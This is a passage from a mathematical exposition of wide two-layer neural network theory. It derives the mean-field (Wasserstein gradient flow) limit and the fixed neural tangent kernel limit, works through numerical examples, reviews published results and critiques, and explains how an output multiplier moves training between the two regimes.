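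The two energies have nearly the same form. The magnet's is −N/2 times the square of the average spin, in suitable units, and the network's pair energy is +m/2 times the mean square of the average neuron output. The signs differ because aligning the spins lowers the magnet's energy, while making the neurons' outputs similar raises the network's pair energy. Plain gradient descent also has no entropy term, so the factor 1/m in the network balances two forces, rather than energy and entropy as in the magnet.

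A system's energy can be proportional to its number of parts without being the sum of the parts' energies. *The world of long-range interactions* (2017) illustrates this with a magnet in which half of the spins point up and half point down, so the total magnetization is zero. Each half has negative energy on its own, but the whole magnet has zero energy. Similarly, if half of a network's neurons output g(x) and the other half output −g(x), each half has positive pair energy on its own, but the whole network has zero pair energy. We therefore cannot understand a wide network by cutting it into blocks and training each block alone.

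### The force on one neuron

Inserting the definitions of V and U into the velocity gives

dθᵢ/dt = E[y ∇φ(x; θᵢ)] − E[f(x) ∇φ(x; θᵢ)] = E[r(x) ∇φ(x; θᵢ)].

The other neurons affect each neuron's motion only through the network output f, which appears in the residual r = y − f. With 10,000 neurons and 1,000 training examples, we can therefore compute 1,000 residuals instead of 10⁸ forces between pairs of neurons.

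The velocity is also minus the slope of a potential,

Ψ(θ; ρ̂) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ̂(dθ′) = −E[r(x) φ(x; θ)],

which Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, call the mean potential. It is low at parameter values whose output matches what the network still misses. All the neurons share this one landscape, and each moves downhill in it. As they move, the residual changes and so does the landscape.

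For a neuron with parameters (a, w), the two parts of the velocity are

da/dt = E[r σ(w·x)] and dw/dt = a E[r σ′(w·x) x].

The output weight increases if the neuron tends to be active where the residual is positive. The input weights move with a velocity proportional to a, so a neuron with a = 0 keeps the same input weights until its output weight changes. If two neurons have the same w and opposite values of a, their input weights move in opposite directions.

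Only the residual r depends on the choice of loss. For another differentiable loss, r becomes minus the derivative of that loss with respect to the output. Mei and colleagues make this substitution heuristically.

### From m neurons to one density

To turn m equations into one, choose any smooth function χ(θ) that vanishes outside a bounded region, and follow its average over the neurons. If χ is close to 1 inside some region and 0 outside, for example, the average is roughly the share of neurons in that region. By the chain rule,

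d/dt (1/m) Σᵢ χ(θᵢ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇χ(θᵢ)·dθᵢ/dt = −(1/m) Σᵢ ∇χ(θᵢ)·∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ̂).

Both sides are averages over the empirical distribution, so the labels of the neurons have gone:

d/dt ∫ χ(θ) ρ̂(dθ) = −∫ ∇χ(θ)·∇Ψ(θ; ρ̂) ρ̂(dθ).

If ρ̂ were a smooth density ρ, integration by parts would move the derivative from χ to the other factors, and the right side would become ∫ χ ∇·(ρ∇Ψ) dθ. Since this holds for every χ, the density must satisfy

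∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ)).

This is the mean-field equation, which Mei and colleagues call distributional dynamics. Since ρ̂ is a cloud of points, it has no derivative in the ordinary sense, so for ρ̂ the equation is shorthand for the statement about averages of χ, called the weak form.

The derivation so far does not assume that m is large, so under gradient flow the empirical distribution of even 5 neurons solves the equation exactly. As Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden point out, the finite network and its limit differ only in the initial condition. The finite network starts from m points drawn at random from a distribution, while the limit starts from the distribution itself.

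The neurons are independent at the start, so by the law of large numbers ρ̂ approaches the initial density ρ₀ as m grows. We also need populations that start close together to stay close during training. Two slightly different populations produce slightly different residuals, and hence slightly different forces. If the forces vary smoothly enough, the distance between the populations at time t is at most e^(Ct) times the initial distance, for some constant C. The initial distance goes to zero as m grows, so the bound at any fixed time does too.

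### What the terms mean

In the mean-field equation, −∇Ψ is the velocity of a neuron at θ. Multiplying this velocity by the density gives the flux −ρ∇Ψ, the mass crossing a unit of surface per unit time. The divergence ∇· of the flux measures how much more mass leaves a small region than enters it. If 0.6 of the mass enters a region per unit time and 0.5 leaves, the region gains 0.1.

An equation of this type is a continuity equation, which also describes a fluid in which no matter appears or disappears. Mass moves continuously, so it cannot jump from one place to another. For example, Mei and colleagues note that if the neurons occupy two separate regions throughout some period, the share in each region must stay constant.

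The velocity depends on the density through the residual, which makes the equation nonlinear. Random noise in each neuron's motion would add a diffusion term.

### Steepest descent with a cost for moving mass

The mean-field equation is a Wasserstein gradient flow, so the density follows the steepest descent of the loss when distance is measured by how far mass must travel. The squared Wasserstein distance W₂(ρ, ρ′)² is the smallest average squared distance that mass travels, over all ways of moving the mass of ρ to form ρ′. Shifting all the mass by 0.1 gives W₂² = 0.01, and so does moving 1% of it by a distance of 1, provided no other way of forming the same density has a smaller average squared distance.

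Over a short time τ, the new density approximately solves a minimization problem:

ρ(t+τ) ≈ the ρ that minimizes L(ρ) + W₂(ρ, ρ(t))²/(2τ).

Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto introduced this scheme in 1998 for the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes diffusing particles. For m neurons that each make a small move Δθᵢ, the squared distance is (1/m) Σᵢ |Δθᵢ|², because each neuron has a mass of 1/m. Setting the derivative with respect to Δθᵢ to zero gives

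Δθᵢ = −τ m ∇L,

where the gradient is with respect to θᵢ. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of m. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, justify the factor m in the same way.

The transport penalty also explains why training does not lower the loss by moving a few neurons a long way at once. The loss is convex in ρ because mixing two densities mixes their outputs, so the loss of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the two losses. Suppose that moving a small fraction s of the neurons over a distance D would lower the loss by gs. The penalty for this move is sD²/(2τ), which exceeds gs when τ < D²/(2g), however small s is. Shifting all the neurons by a small δ along a slope lowers the loss by an amount proportional to δ and adds a penalty of only δ²/(2τ), so a small enough shift always lowers the total. Training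 therefore follows local slopes even though the loss is convex, and can stop short of the best density unless further conditions hold.

Along the flow the loss falls at the rate

dL/dt = −∫ |∇Ψ(θ; ρ)|² ρ(dθ),

the average squared speed of the neurons. It can stay constant only if almost every neuron is at rest.

### A kernel that changes with the density

Taking χ to be a neuron's output φ(x; θ) at one input x gives the rate of change of the network's output there:

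df(x)/dt = E[r(x′) K(x, x′; ρ)], with K(x, x′; ρ) = ∫ ∇φ(x; θ)·∇φ(x′; θ) ρ(dθ).

K is the neural tangent kernel. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derive this equation and note that K depends on the current density ρ. Here K is an average over neurons that have moved, whereas in the kernel limit the average always runs over the initial neurons. We therefore have to track ρ as well as the output to predict how the output will change next.

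A case with one training example can be solved by hand. Let the input be x = 1 and the target y = 2, and use ReLU neurons with one input weight each. Half of the mass starts at (a, w) = (1, 1) and half at (−1, 1), so the initial output is zero. While w is positive, φ = aw, and the equations of motion are da/dt = rw and dw/dt = ra, where r is the residual. If s is the integral of r over time, the first half is at (eˢ, eˢ) and the second at (−e⁻ˢ, e⁻ˢ). The output is therefore sinh(2s), and the kernel, the average of a² + w², is 2 cosh(2s).

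Training ends when the output is 2. By then, the first group has reached about (2.06, 2.06) and the second about (−0.49, 0.49). The kernel has risen from 2 to 2√5, or about 4.47, because the useful neurons have grown more than the others have shrunk. The residual takes 1.28 units of time to fall to 1% of its initial value with the moving density, compared with 2.30 if the kernel were fixed at 2.

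### The four derivations of 2018

Four groups obtained the mean-field equation in 2018 by different routes. Mei and colleagues posted theirs first. They analyse stochastic gradient descent in which each step uses a fresh example. Their step size ε goes to zero as the width goes to infinity, and the k-th step corresponds to time kε. They prove that the empirical distribution converges and bound the error at finite m and ε. The proof assumes that neuron outputs are bounded and that the forces are bounded and vary smoothly. The bound on outputs excludes neurons of the form a σ(w·x) whose output weight a can grow without limit. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) removed this restriction in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*.

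Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden apply the test-function argument above to gradient flow on the exact loss. To find the next correction, they subtract the limiting equation from the exact equation for m neurons and multiply the difference by √m. As m grows, this gives a linear equation for the fluctuations. They then extend the calculation to stochastic gradient descent with batch sizes that grow with m.

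Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, keep the learning rate constant and count m steps as one unit of time. One step moves a neuron by about 1/m. For m = 10,000, the systematic parts of 10,000 steps of size 0.0001 add up to 1, while their random parts add up to about 0.01. The noise from choosing examples at random therefore disappears in the limit, and the factor 1/m takes the place of a decaying learning rate.

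Their proof first shows that the random paths of the empirical distribution cannot spread out or jump too much, so they converge along some subsequence of widths. It then shows that any such limit satisfies the mean-field equation, and that the equation has only one solution. This method gives no rate of convergence, but it does not require bounded gradients or bounded neuron outputs. The activation function must be smooth and bounded, and the data and initial weights must not have very heavy tails. They also prove propagation of chaos for the trained neurons.

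In an experiment on the MNIST digits, they compared histograms of the trained output weights for widths of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000. The last three were nearly identical. Their network ended in a softmax, which turns the outputs into class probabilities, so the experiment suggests that the weight distribution also converges outside the theorem's squared-loss setting.

Chizat and Bach treat any smooth convex loss, with an optional penalty on the parameters that need not be smooth. They use exact gradients and continuous time. The empirical distribution of m neurons is already a Wasserstein gradient flow, so they use the existing theory of such flows for existence and uniqueness. Their theorem requires no randomness, only that the starting distributions converge and their points lie in a suitable set, such as a ball. The distributions at later times then converge too. The theorem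 also covers problems other than neural networks, such as locating a few sharp spikes in a blurred signal. They use the limit mainly as a step towards proving that training reaches the best fit.

| Work | Training rule | Time per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | one fresh example per step | ε, which goes to zero | convergence with error bounds |
| Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden | exact gradient, then random batches | continuous at first | formal limit and fluctuations |
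| Sirignano and Spiliopoulos | one random example per step | 1/m | convergence without a rate |
| Chizat and Bach | exact gradient | continuous | convergence without a rate, for general losses |

The ReLU has a corner at zero, so it does not meet the usual smoothness conditions. According to Bach and Chizat, results for it require stronger assumptions on the data and the initial weights.

### Two Gaussians with the same mean

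Mei and colleagues test the equation on a classification problem with enough symmetry that the equation can be solved numerically. Half of the inputs have the label y = +1 and come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 + Δ in each of d directions. The other half have y = −1 and standard deviation 1 − Δ. Both Gaussians are centred at zero, so the classes can be separated by the length of the input but not by a straight boundary. For Δ = 0.8 and d = 40, typical lengths are about 11.4 for y = +1 and 1.3 for y = −1.

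Each neuron computes φ(x; w) = σ(w·x), with no output weight. The activation function σ is −2.5 below 0.5, rises linearly between 0.5 and 1.5, and is 7.5 above 1.5.

For each label, w·x is a Gaussian number whose spread depends only on the length of w, which we call R to keep it apart from the residual. So V depends only on R. U depends on the two lengths and the angle between the weight vectors. If the density has no preferred direction, averaging over the angle leaves a potential ψ that depends on R alone. Every neuron then moves straight outwards or inwards, and the density keeps its symmetry. The density p of the lengths satisfies an equation in one dimension instead of 40:

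∂p/∂t = ∂/∂R (p ∂ψ(R; p)/∂R).

A second simplification applies when d is very large. Let q₊(R) and q₋(R) be the average outputs of a neuron of length R on the wide and narrow classes. Weight vectors in random directions are then almost perpendicular, and the network's output is nearly constant on each class. These constants, f₊ and f₋, are the averages of q₊ and q₋ over p. A neuron's length changes at the rate

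dR/dt = ½(1 − f₊) q₊′(R) − ½(1 + f₋) q₋′(R),

so the whole population interacts through two numbers.

In the simulation with Δ = 0.8, the initial weight vectors have lengths close to 0.8. At that length the formulas give f₊ ≈ 0 and f₋ ≈ −2.5, while the targets are 1 and −1. Both outputs are too low and increase with R, so the neurons first move outwards. The lengths then have to spread out, because the wide class requires a length of about 1.4 and the narrow class about 4.6, and no single length fits both. One density that fits both classes exactly has 76% of the neurons at a length of 5.7 and 24% at zero.

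Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons with d = 40 in a single run of stochastic gradient descent and plotted histograms of their lengths after 1,000, 4 million and 10 million steps. Each step adds 2 × 10⁻⁶ r∇φ to a neuron's weights, so the histograms correspond to times 0.002, 8 and 20 in the units used here. They closely matched the predicted density at all three times, including its later spread. Mei and colleagues attribute the remaining discrepancy to the finite values of d and m and call it "insignificant".

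The evidence is a visual comparison, and using only 800 neurons limits its precision. A histogram bar that should contain 80 neurons is typically off by 8 or 9. The predicted curve is also an approximation. Mei and colleagues represented the density by 400 lengths, moved them according to the formulas for infinite d, and pooled 100 such runs with different random starts. The match therefore supports the reduction to one dimension and the replacement of random steps by a smooth flow, but it is not a comparison with an exact solution for infinitely many neurons.

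For Δ = 0.2, theory predicts that the best density puts all the neurons at one length. The simulated lengths stayed close together throughout, and a calculation with only one representative length reproduced well how the loss changed.

The same method works with less symmetry. In another experiment, the two classes differed in only 60 of 320 directions, and each ReLU neuron had a trainable output weight and offset. Four numbers are enough to describe each neuron: the output weight, the offset, and the lengths of the parts of w inside and outside the 60 directions. The prediction followed a network of 800 neurons well for about a million steps. Agreement generally improved as the width, the number of inputs and the number of informative directions increased.

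## Deriving the fixed kernel under 1/sqrt(m) scaling

With an output factor of 1/√m, initial weights of order one and a learning rate of order one, the neuron density stays at its initial value ρ₀ in the limit. The output still changes enough to fit the data, because it depends on deviations from ρ₀ that are too small to affect the limiting density. We derive the equation for the output by tracking these deviations.

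### The output as a scaled deviation

As an average over the empirical distribution, the output is

f(x) = √m ∫ φ(x; θ) ρ̂(dθ).

Suppose the initial output weights have mean zero and are independent of the input weights. The average of φ(x; θ) = a σ(w·x) over ρ₀ is then zero at every input, so subtracting it changes nothing:

f(x) = √m ∫ φ(x; θ) (ρ̂ − ρ₀)(dθ) = ∫ φ(x; θ) g(dθ), where g = √m (ρ̂ − ρ₀).

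The scaled deviation g is positive where there are more neurons than ρ₀ predicts and negative where there are fewer. In a network of 10,000 neurons, a region that should hold half of them might hold 5,050. Its share is 0.005 too high, so g assigns the region √10,000 × 0.005 = 0.5.

At the start, g comes from the random draw alone, and the output has the Gaussian limit that Neal found, with mean zero and covariance

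C(x, x′) = ⟨a²⟩ ⟨σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)⟩.

Here ⟨·⟩ denotes an average over ρ₀, while E is still an average over the data.

### Small moves that add up

With a learning rate of 1, neuron i has velocity

dθᵢ/dt = (1/√m) E[r(x′) ∇φ(x′; θᵢ)],

so it moves a distance of order 1/√m in a fixed time. For any smooth function χ, the average over the neurons changes at the rate

d/dt ∫ χ(θ) ρ̂(dθ) = (1/√m) ∫ ∇χ(θ)·E[r(x′) ∇φ(x′; θ)] ρ̂(dθ).

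This rate goes to zero as m grows, so ρ̂ approaches ρ₀ at every fixed time. Multiplying both sides by √m gives the rate for g:

d/dt ∫ χ(θ) g(dθ) = ∫ ∇χ(θ)·E[r(x′) ∇φ(x′; θ)] ρ̂(dθ).

The factor 1/√m has gone, so g changes by order one. On the right we can replace ρ̂ by ρ₀ with an error that vanishes in the limit. Taking χ to be the neuron output φ(x; θ) then gives

df(x)/dt = E[r(x′) K₀(x, x′)], with K₀(x, x′) = ⟨∇φ(x; θ)·∇φ(x′; θ)⟩.

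K₀ is the neural tangent kernel at the start of training. It stays constant because it is an average over a density that does not change. With K₀ constant and r = y − f, the equation is linear in f.

The small moves add up because their effects on the output have the same sign. If the signs were random, the effects would mostly cancel. For example, if there is one training example and its residual is positive, training changes the input weights so that neurons with a positive output weight become more active and neurons with a negative output weight become less active. Both changes raise the output.

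The curvature of φ changes each neuron's output by order 1/m. Summed over m neurons and divided by √m, these changes contribute order 1/√m to the network's output, which vanishes as m grows. In the limit, the network is therefore linear in the changes to its parameters, although it remains nonlinear in x.

In the earlier example with one training point, the kernel ends at 2√(1 + 4/m) under the 1/√m scaling, compared with 2√5 in the mean-field limit. For m = 10,000, the two groups of neurons move only from (1, 1) and (−1, 1) to about (1.01, 1.01) and (−0.99, 0.99), and the kernel rises from 2 to 2.0004.

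### The limit theorem and its step size

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Neural Networks with the Xavier Initialization*, prove this limit for stochastic gradient descent with one random example per step. Their assumptions, which include a fixed set of M examples, are nearly the same as those for exponents between 1/2 and 1. As m grows, the output at the training points converges in distribution to the solution of the linear equation for df/dt derived above, with the right side multiplied by a constant η₀. The solution starts from a random Gaussian with covariance C. The neuron density converges to ρ₀ at all times, so all the randomness in the limit comes from the starting function.

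The learning rate is η₀/m per step, and one unit of time is m steps. With the 1/√m output factor, each step moves a parameter by order m^(−3/2), or about 10⁻⁶ for a width of 10,000. After 10,000 steps, which is one unit of time at this width, the parameter has moved about 0.01. The noise from choosing examples at random vanishes, as it does in the mean-field limit.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos describe this step size as a requirement for the limit. It is required if the number of steps grows in proportion to m. If the number of steps is fixed, a constant learning rate also leaves the kernel fixed, as the power counting showed. The output then moves in discrete jumps rather than along a smooth curve, and the noise from choosing single examples remains.

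The proof expands each step in a Taylor series, separates its average from its noise, and then proceeds like their mean-field proof. Uniqueness is easier to prove here because the equation is linear.

### The two parts of the kernel

K₀ is the same kernel as for exponents between 1/2 and 1, and it is a sum of two parts:

K₀(x, x′) = ⟨σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)⟩ + ⟨a² σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′)⟩ x·x′.

The first part comes from training the output weights and the second from training the input weights. If all the output weights start at zero, the second part is zero, because the gradient with respect to a neuron's input weights is zero when a = 0.

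For the ReLU with standard Gaussian input weights, both averages have closed forms, which *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* takes from earlier work. If x and x′ have length 1 and form an angle ω, and ⟨a²⟩ = 1, they give

K₀ = (1/2π) [sin ω + (π − ω) cos ω] + (1/2π) (π − ω) cos ω.

| Angle between inputs | Output-weight part | Input-weight part | K₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
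| 60° | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 120° | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correction at one input therefore moves the output at an input 60° away by about half as much. At 120° the output moves slightly in the opposite direction.

### Solving the equation on M training points

Put the outputs at the M training points into a vector f, the targets into a vector y and the values of K₀ into an M × M matrix K. With η₀ = 1, the equation becomes df/dt = K(y − f)/M, and its solution is

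y − f(t) = e^(−tK/M) (y − f(0)).

The matrix exponential acts separately on each eigenvector of K, so the component of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor e^(−λt/M).

For a ReLU network with two training points 60° apart, the kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.47 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1.47 for the sum of the two residuals and 0.53 for their difference. The sum takes 6.3 units of time to fall to 1% of its initial value and the difference takes 17.4, so the network learns what the two targets have in common faster than it learns how they differ.

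If K is positive definite, all its eigenvalues are positive, so every component of the residual goes to zero and the network fits all M targets. If an eigenvalue were zero, the corresponding component would stay at its initial value. The squared loss is convex as a function of the outputs, and in the kernel limit training is gradient descent on the outputs, with the gradient multiplied by the fixed matrix K. The same argument does not work directly for the loss as a function of the network's weights, because that function is not convex.

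At a new input x, let k(x) be the vector of kernel values between x and the training points. Integrating the equation there gives the final output,

f∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ f₀],

where f₀(x) is the initial output at x and f₀ without an argument contains the initial outputs at the training points. The first term is kernel regression without a penalty on the size of the solution. It is what remains after averaging over many random initial networks. The second is the part of the initial function that training does not remove, and it is zero at the training points.

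### When the kernel matrix is positive definite

For any vector v with M entries,

vᵀKv = ⟨|Σⱼ vⱼ ∇φ(xⱼ; θ)|²⟩.

This is never negative. It is zero only if the same combination of gradients vanishes for almost every neuron drawn from the initial density, so K is positive definite when no such combination exists.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos give a sufficient condition for activations that rise from −1 or 0 to 1, when the input weights are Gaussian and the output weights start at zero. They require only that the training inputs be distinct, which is too weak for a network without biases. Because tanh is odd, a tanh network without biases always satisfies f(−x) = −f(x). It cannot output 1 at both x and −x at any width, and the kernel matrix for these two points is singular.

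A ReLU network without biases has a similar restriction. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x. Three pairs of opposite points on a circle therefore give a singular matrix, because a linear function in the plane cannot take arbitrary values at three points. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* drops the biases but treats any distinct points on the sphere as sufficient for a nonsingular matrix, which is false for these six points.

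The condition that works for both activations is that no two inputs are parallel, counting opposite directions as parallel. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) lists this as a known result for Gaussian input weights. Appending a 1 to every input, which is equivalent to adding a bias, makes any two distinct inputs non-parallel. The initial weights also have to be spread out. In Zhu's counterexample, σ is tanh and all input weights and biases start at zero, so the kernel reduces to x·x′ and its matrix is singular whenever there are more examples than input dimensions.

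The derivation above covers a fixed length of time, but fitting the data exactly takes infinite time. Extending the derivation to all times leads to a circular argument: the kernel stays near K₀ if the neurons move little, the neurons move little if the residual decays quickly, and the residual decays quickly if the kernel stays near K₀. Zhu resolves this with a proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, that considers the first time at which the kernel would have drifted too far and shows that no such time exists.

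Zhu's theorem applies to smooth, bounded activations, the squared loss, frozen biases and neurons paired so that the initial output is zero. Suppose the loss sums over the examples and the eigenvalues of K are at least λ₀ > 0. If the network is wide enough, the squared residual is then at most |y|² e^(−λ₀t/2) with high probability. Each neuron moves by order 1/√m over all of training. The width that guarantees this grows like M⁴/λ₀⁴ for targets of order one. For tanh networks with 16 or 32 examples, it is between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶ neurons. These widths are sufficient but not necessary, so a narrower network may behave the same way.

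### The same kernel for networks of any depth

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the name "neural tangent kernel" in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and derived the fixed kernel differently. They treat training as a path in the space of functions, along which the output moves by steepest descent with respect to the kernel, rather than following a density of neurons. They train by gradient flow, and their networks can have any number of layers, each with a factor of one over the square root of the previous layer's width.

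The first theorem shows that the random initial kernel converges to a deterministic one. This limit is defined layer by layer, with each new layer multiplying the previous kernel by an average of σ′σ′ and adding an average of σσ. With one hidden layer, this gives K₀ with ⟨a²⟩ = 1, apart from bias terms and a factor of 1/d on x·x′. The second theorem shows that the kernel stays constant over a fixed training time if the total size of the residual over that time is bounded. The squared loss meets this condition because its residual never grows. The proofs let the widths go to infinity one layer at a time, which makes no difference with one hidden layer.

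For 512 MNIST digits and a very wide network, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues of K/M were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error along the first component, which is almost a constant function, falls to 1% of its initial value in about 100 units of time, while the error along the second takes about 4,300. Stopping training early therefore leaves out the components with small eigenvalues, which are often noisier.

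Jacot and colleagues also trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 towards a target that differed from the initial output by a multiple of the second component. In the limit, the output should move in a straight line towards this target, and the wider networks stayed closer to that line. The narrower networks converged faster, and the authors attribute this to growth of the kernel during training. The kernel of the one-example network also grows more when the network is narrower, rising from 2 to 2.04 at width 100, which is a hundred times the rise at width 10,000.

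Since the solution is linear in the initial function, the output stays Gaussian throughout training if it starts Gaussian. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) bounds the Wasserstein distance between a finite network's output and this Gaussian approximation at any training time. The bound decreases polynomially as the width grows.

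### Linear response of a state that does not change

Physicists use linear response theory when a weak force acts on a large system. They calculate the change to first order in the force, using averages over the undisturbed state. The kernel limit has this form. In the notation of the mean-field equation, the scaled deviation satisfies

∂g/∂t = −∇·(ρ₀ E[r ∇φ]), with r = y − ∫ φ(x; θ) g(dθ).

Unlike the mean-field equation, this one is linear, because the fixed density ρ₀ multiplies the force and g enters only through r.

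A magnet with independent spins in a weak field responds similarly. In suitable units, a field h gives each spin an average of about h. With 10,000 spins and h = 0.01, on average 5,050 point up and 4,950 point down. The field hardly changes a typical spin, but the total of 100 is as large as the random fluctuations without a field, and dividing it by √10,000 gives 1. In the network, r/√m corresponds to the field and K₀ to the response coefficient. The force weakens as the output approaches the target, so the response stops by itself.

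The comparison with a magnet is inexact in two ways. First, a magnet's undisturbed state is an equilibrium, whereas ρ₀ can be any suitable initial density. ρ₀ stays in place because the force on each neuron is of order 1/√m, not because the forces balance. Second, the size of a magnet's random fluctuations at equilibrium also determines its response to a field. In the network, the covariance C of the fluctuations generally differs from the kernel K₀ of the response, although the two agree if ⟨a²⟩ = 1 and only the output weights train.

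### What the limit leaves out

In the kernel limit, the hidden neurons' features depend on the random initialization and not on the data. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) says the most widely discussed shortcoming of the theory is that the architecture fixes the features before the network is trained on any data.

Training the input weights still has an effect. In the ReLU example, they contribute half of the kernel at zero angle.

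Part of the random initial function f₀ also remains away from the training points. Take one ReLU training point and a test input at 90° to it, with ⟨a²⟩ = 1. The part of f₀ that remains at the test input has a standard deviation of 0.68, however wide the network is. If the targets are of order one, this is a large random error. Averaging many networks reduces it, and starting the neurons in pairs with opposite output weights removes it. Pairing makes the initial kernel slightly noisier, since the kernel is then an average over m/2 independent neurons instead of m. As *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* points out, theorists often start the network function at zero, although ordinary networks do not begin there.

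### Challenges from 2025

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* disputes the claim that features stay fixed, although for one hidden layer it accepts Yang and Hu's conclusion that the features remain random. Its experiment trains a ReLU network on words from the text8 collection. The paper calls this network "two-layer", but it has two hidden layers. The norm of the change in the last hidden layer was 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at 30,000.

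The norm of the change in activations can remain non-zero in the kernel limit. If each of m activations changes by about 1/√m, the norm of the change is of order one, while the norm of the layer itself grows like √m, so the relative change vanishes. As m grows, the norm of the change should therefore level off, and the largest change in any single neuron should fall. The measurements do not follow this pattern, since the largest change rose from 0.096 to 0.138. These networks were evidently not yet close to their kernel limit, so the experiment provides little evidence about behavior in that limit.

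The paper also proves that the inner product between the hidden activations of two inputs changes during training. It changes with one hidden layer too, but the change is of order one while the inner product itself is of order m, so at a width of 10,000 the relative change is about one part in 10,000. The proof hides this difference in size because it writes the initial inner product as an average over neurons and the later changes as sums over neurons.

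*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) questions whether wide networks behave like kernel regression at all. The researchers drew targets for 1,000 inputs from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the NTK of a network with one hidden layer, and trained on two thirds of the resulting data. Over 50 trials, the mean test error was 0.207 for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons and 0.063 for kernel regression.

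The equivalence holds only after training has converged, and only apart from the random initial function. That function is a draw from a similar Gaussian process, so the part that remains after training should be about as large as the kernel's error. Including it would raise the error to roughly 0.09, which is not enough to explain the gap. The gap may instead be due to the training time. The network trained for 3,000 passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.002, which is 6 units of time if each step uses all the data and about 4,000 if each step uses one example. Six units would be far too few if the smaller eigenvalues resemble those for MNIST. The result shows a gap between a particular trained network and the limit, but it does not contradict the theorem.

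Liu and colleagues also found that the kernel of an untrained network, C, predicted as well as the NTK, and they doubt that the NTK captures training. But C is the output-weight part of K₀, up to a constant factor and bias terms, so regression with C is the limit of a network that trains only its output weights. The similar scores suggest that training the input weights added little for these data.

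The strongest of the three challenges concerns the loss. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) prove in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that with the cross-entropy loss, the kernel of any finite network eventually moves away from its infinite-width limit on the training points. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks, including those with one hidden layer. The cross-entropy loss reaches zero only when the output is infinite. If the kernel stayed near a positive definite limit, training would keep increasing the output, so the parameters would have to grow without bound, which would change the kernel. With the squared loss, the kernel can stay close to its limit throughout training.

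This does not contradict the second theorem of Jacot and colleagues, which fixes the training time and then lets the width go to infinity. Yu and colleagues fix the width and let the time go to infinity. A rough calculation for the one-example network shows how different the two cases can be. With a nearly fixed kernel of 2 and the cross-entropy loss, the output grows like log(2t), and the kernel changes noticeably only when the output reaches about √m. That takes about 10⁴ units of time at a width of 100 and about 10⁴³ at a width of 10,000.

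## Moving between the two limits with one multiplier

One constant, the output multiplier α, connects the mean-field limit to the kernel limit:

f(x) = (α/m) Σᵢ φ(x; θᵢ).

With α = 1 this is the mean-field network, and with α = √m its output factor is 1/√m. Increasing α at fixed width makes the neurons move less and the kernel change less, so the same network can pass from mean-field behaviour to kernel behaviour.

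### Two speeds

With a learning rate of m, as in the mean-field limit, neuron i has velocity α E[r ∇φ(x; θᵢ)]. The output then changes at a rate proportional to α², because α multiplies both the neurons' velocities and their effect on the output. At α = 10 the network would learn about 100 times as fast as at α = 1. Dividing the learning rate by α², or equivalently measuring time in units of 1/α², removes this difference:

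dθᵢ/dt = (1/α) E[r ∇φ(x; θᵢ)].

For α = m^(1−γ), the new learning rate m/α² is m^(2γ−1), which agrees with the power counting.

In their 2019 paper, Mei and colleagues write the infinite-width limit as two coupled equations, one for the density and one for the residual:

∂ρ/∂t = (1/α) ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ), with Ψ(θ; ρ) = −E[r φ(x; θ)],

∂r(x)/∂t = −E[r(x′) K(x, x′; ρ)].

The density equation is the mean-field equation with an extra factor of 1/α, while the residual equation does not contain α explicitly. The residual therefore shrinks at a rate of order one, and the density changes at a rate of order 1/α. The kernel K depends only on the density, so for large α, K stays close to its initial value K₀ while the network learns. The residual then follows the fixed-kernel solution, in which each component decays exponentially.

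This requires an initial output that does not grow with α, so the output weights must again have mean zero and be independent of the input weights.

### The argument for any differentiable model

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the same thing, which they call lazy training, happens in almost any differentiable model. Let h(w) be the output of a model with parameters w, and suppose that h is zero at the starting point w₀ and that we train αh(w) instead of h(w). To change αh by an amount of order one, h has to change by only 1/α, so the parameters need to move only about 1/α. Over that distance, the derivative of h changes by a relative amount of order 1/α, so the model behaves like its linear approximation around w₀. The curvature of h contributes about α × (1/α)² = 1/α to the output, which vanishes for large α.

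A one-parameter model illustrates the effect of the multiplier α. Its output is αh(w), where h(w) = w² − 1, and training starts at w = 1 with a target of 1. With α = 1, training ends at w = 1.41, and the derivative of h rises by 41%. With α = 100, it ends at w = 1.005, and the derivative rises by 0.5%.

To find out when training is lazy, Chizat and colleagues compare two effects of one small gradient step: the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the model's derivative. For the squared loss, the derivative changes much less than the loss if

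κ = (1/α) ‖αh(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

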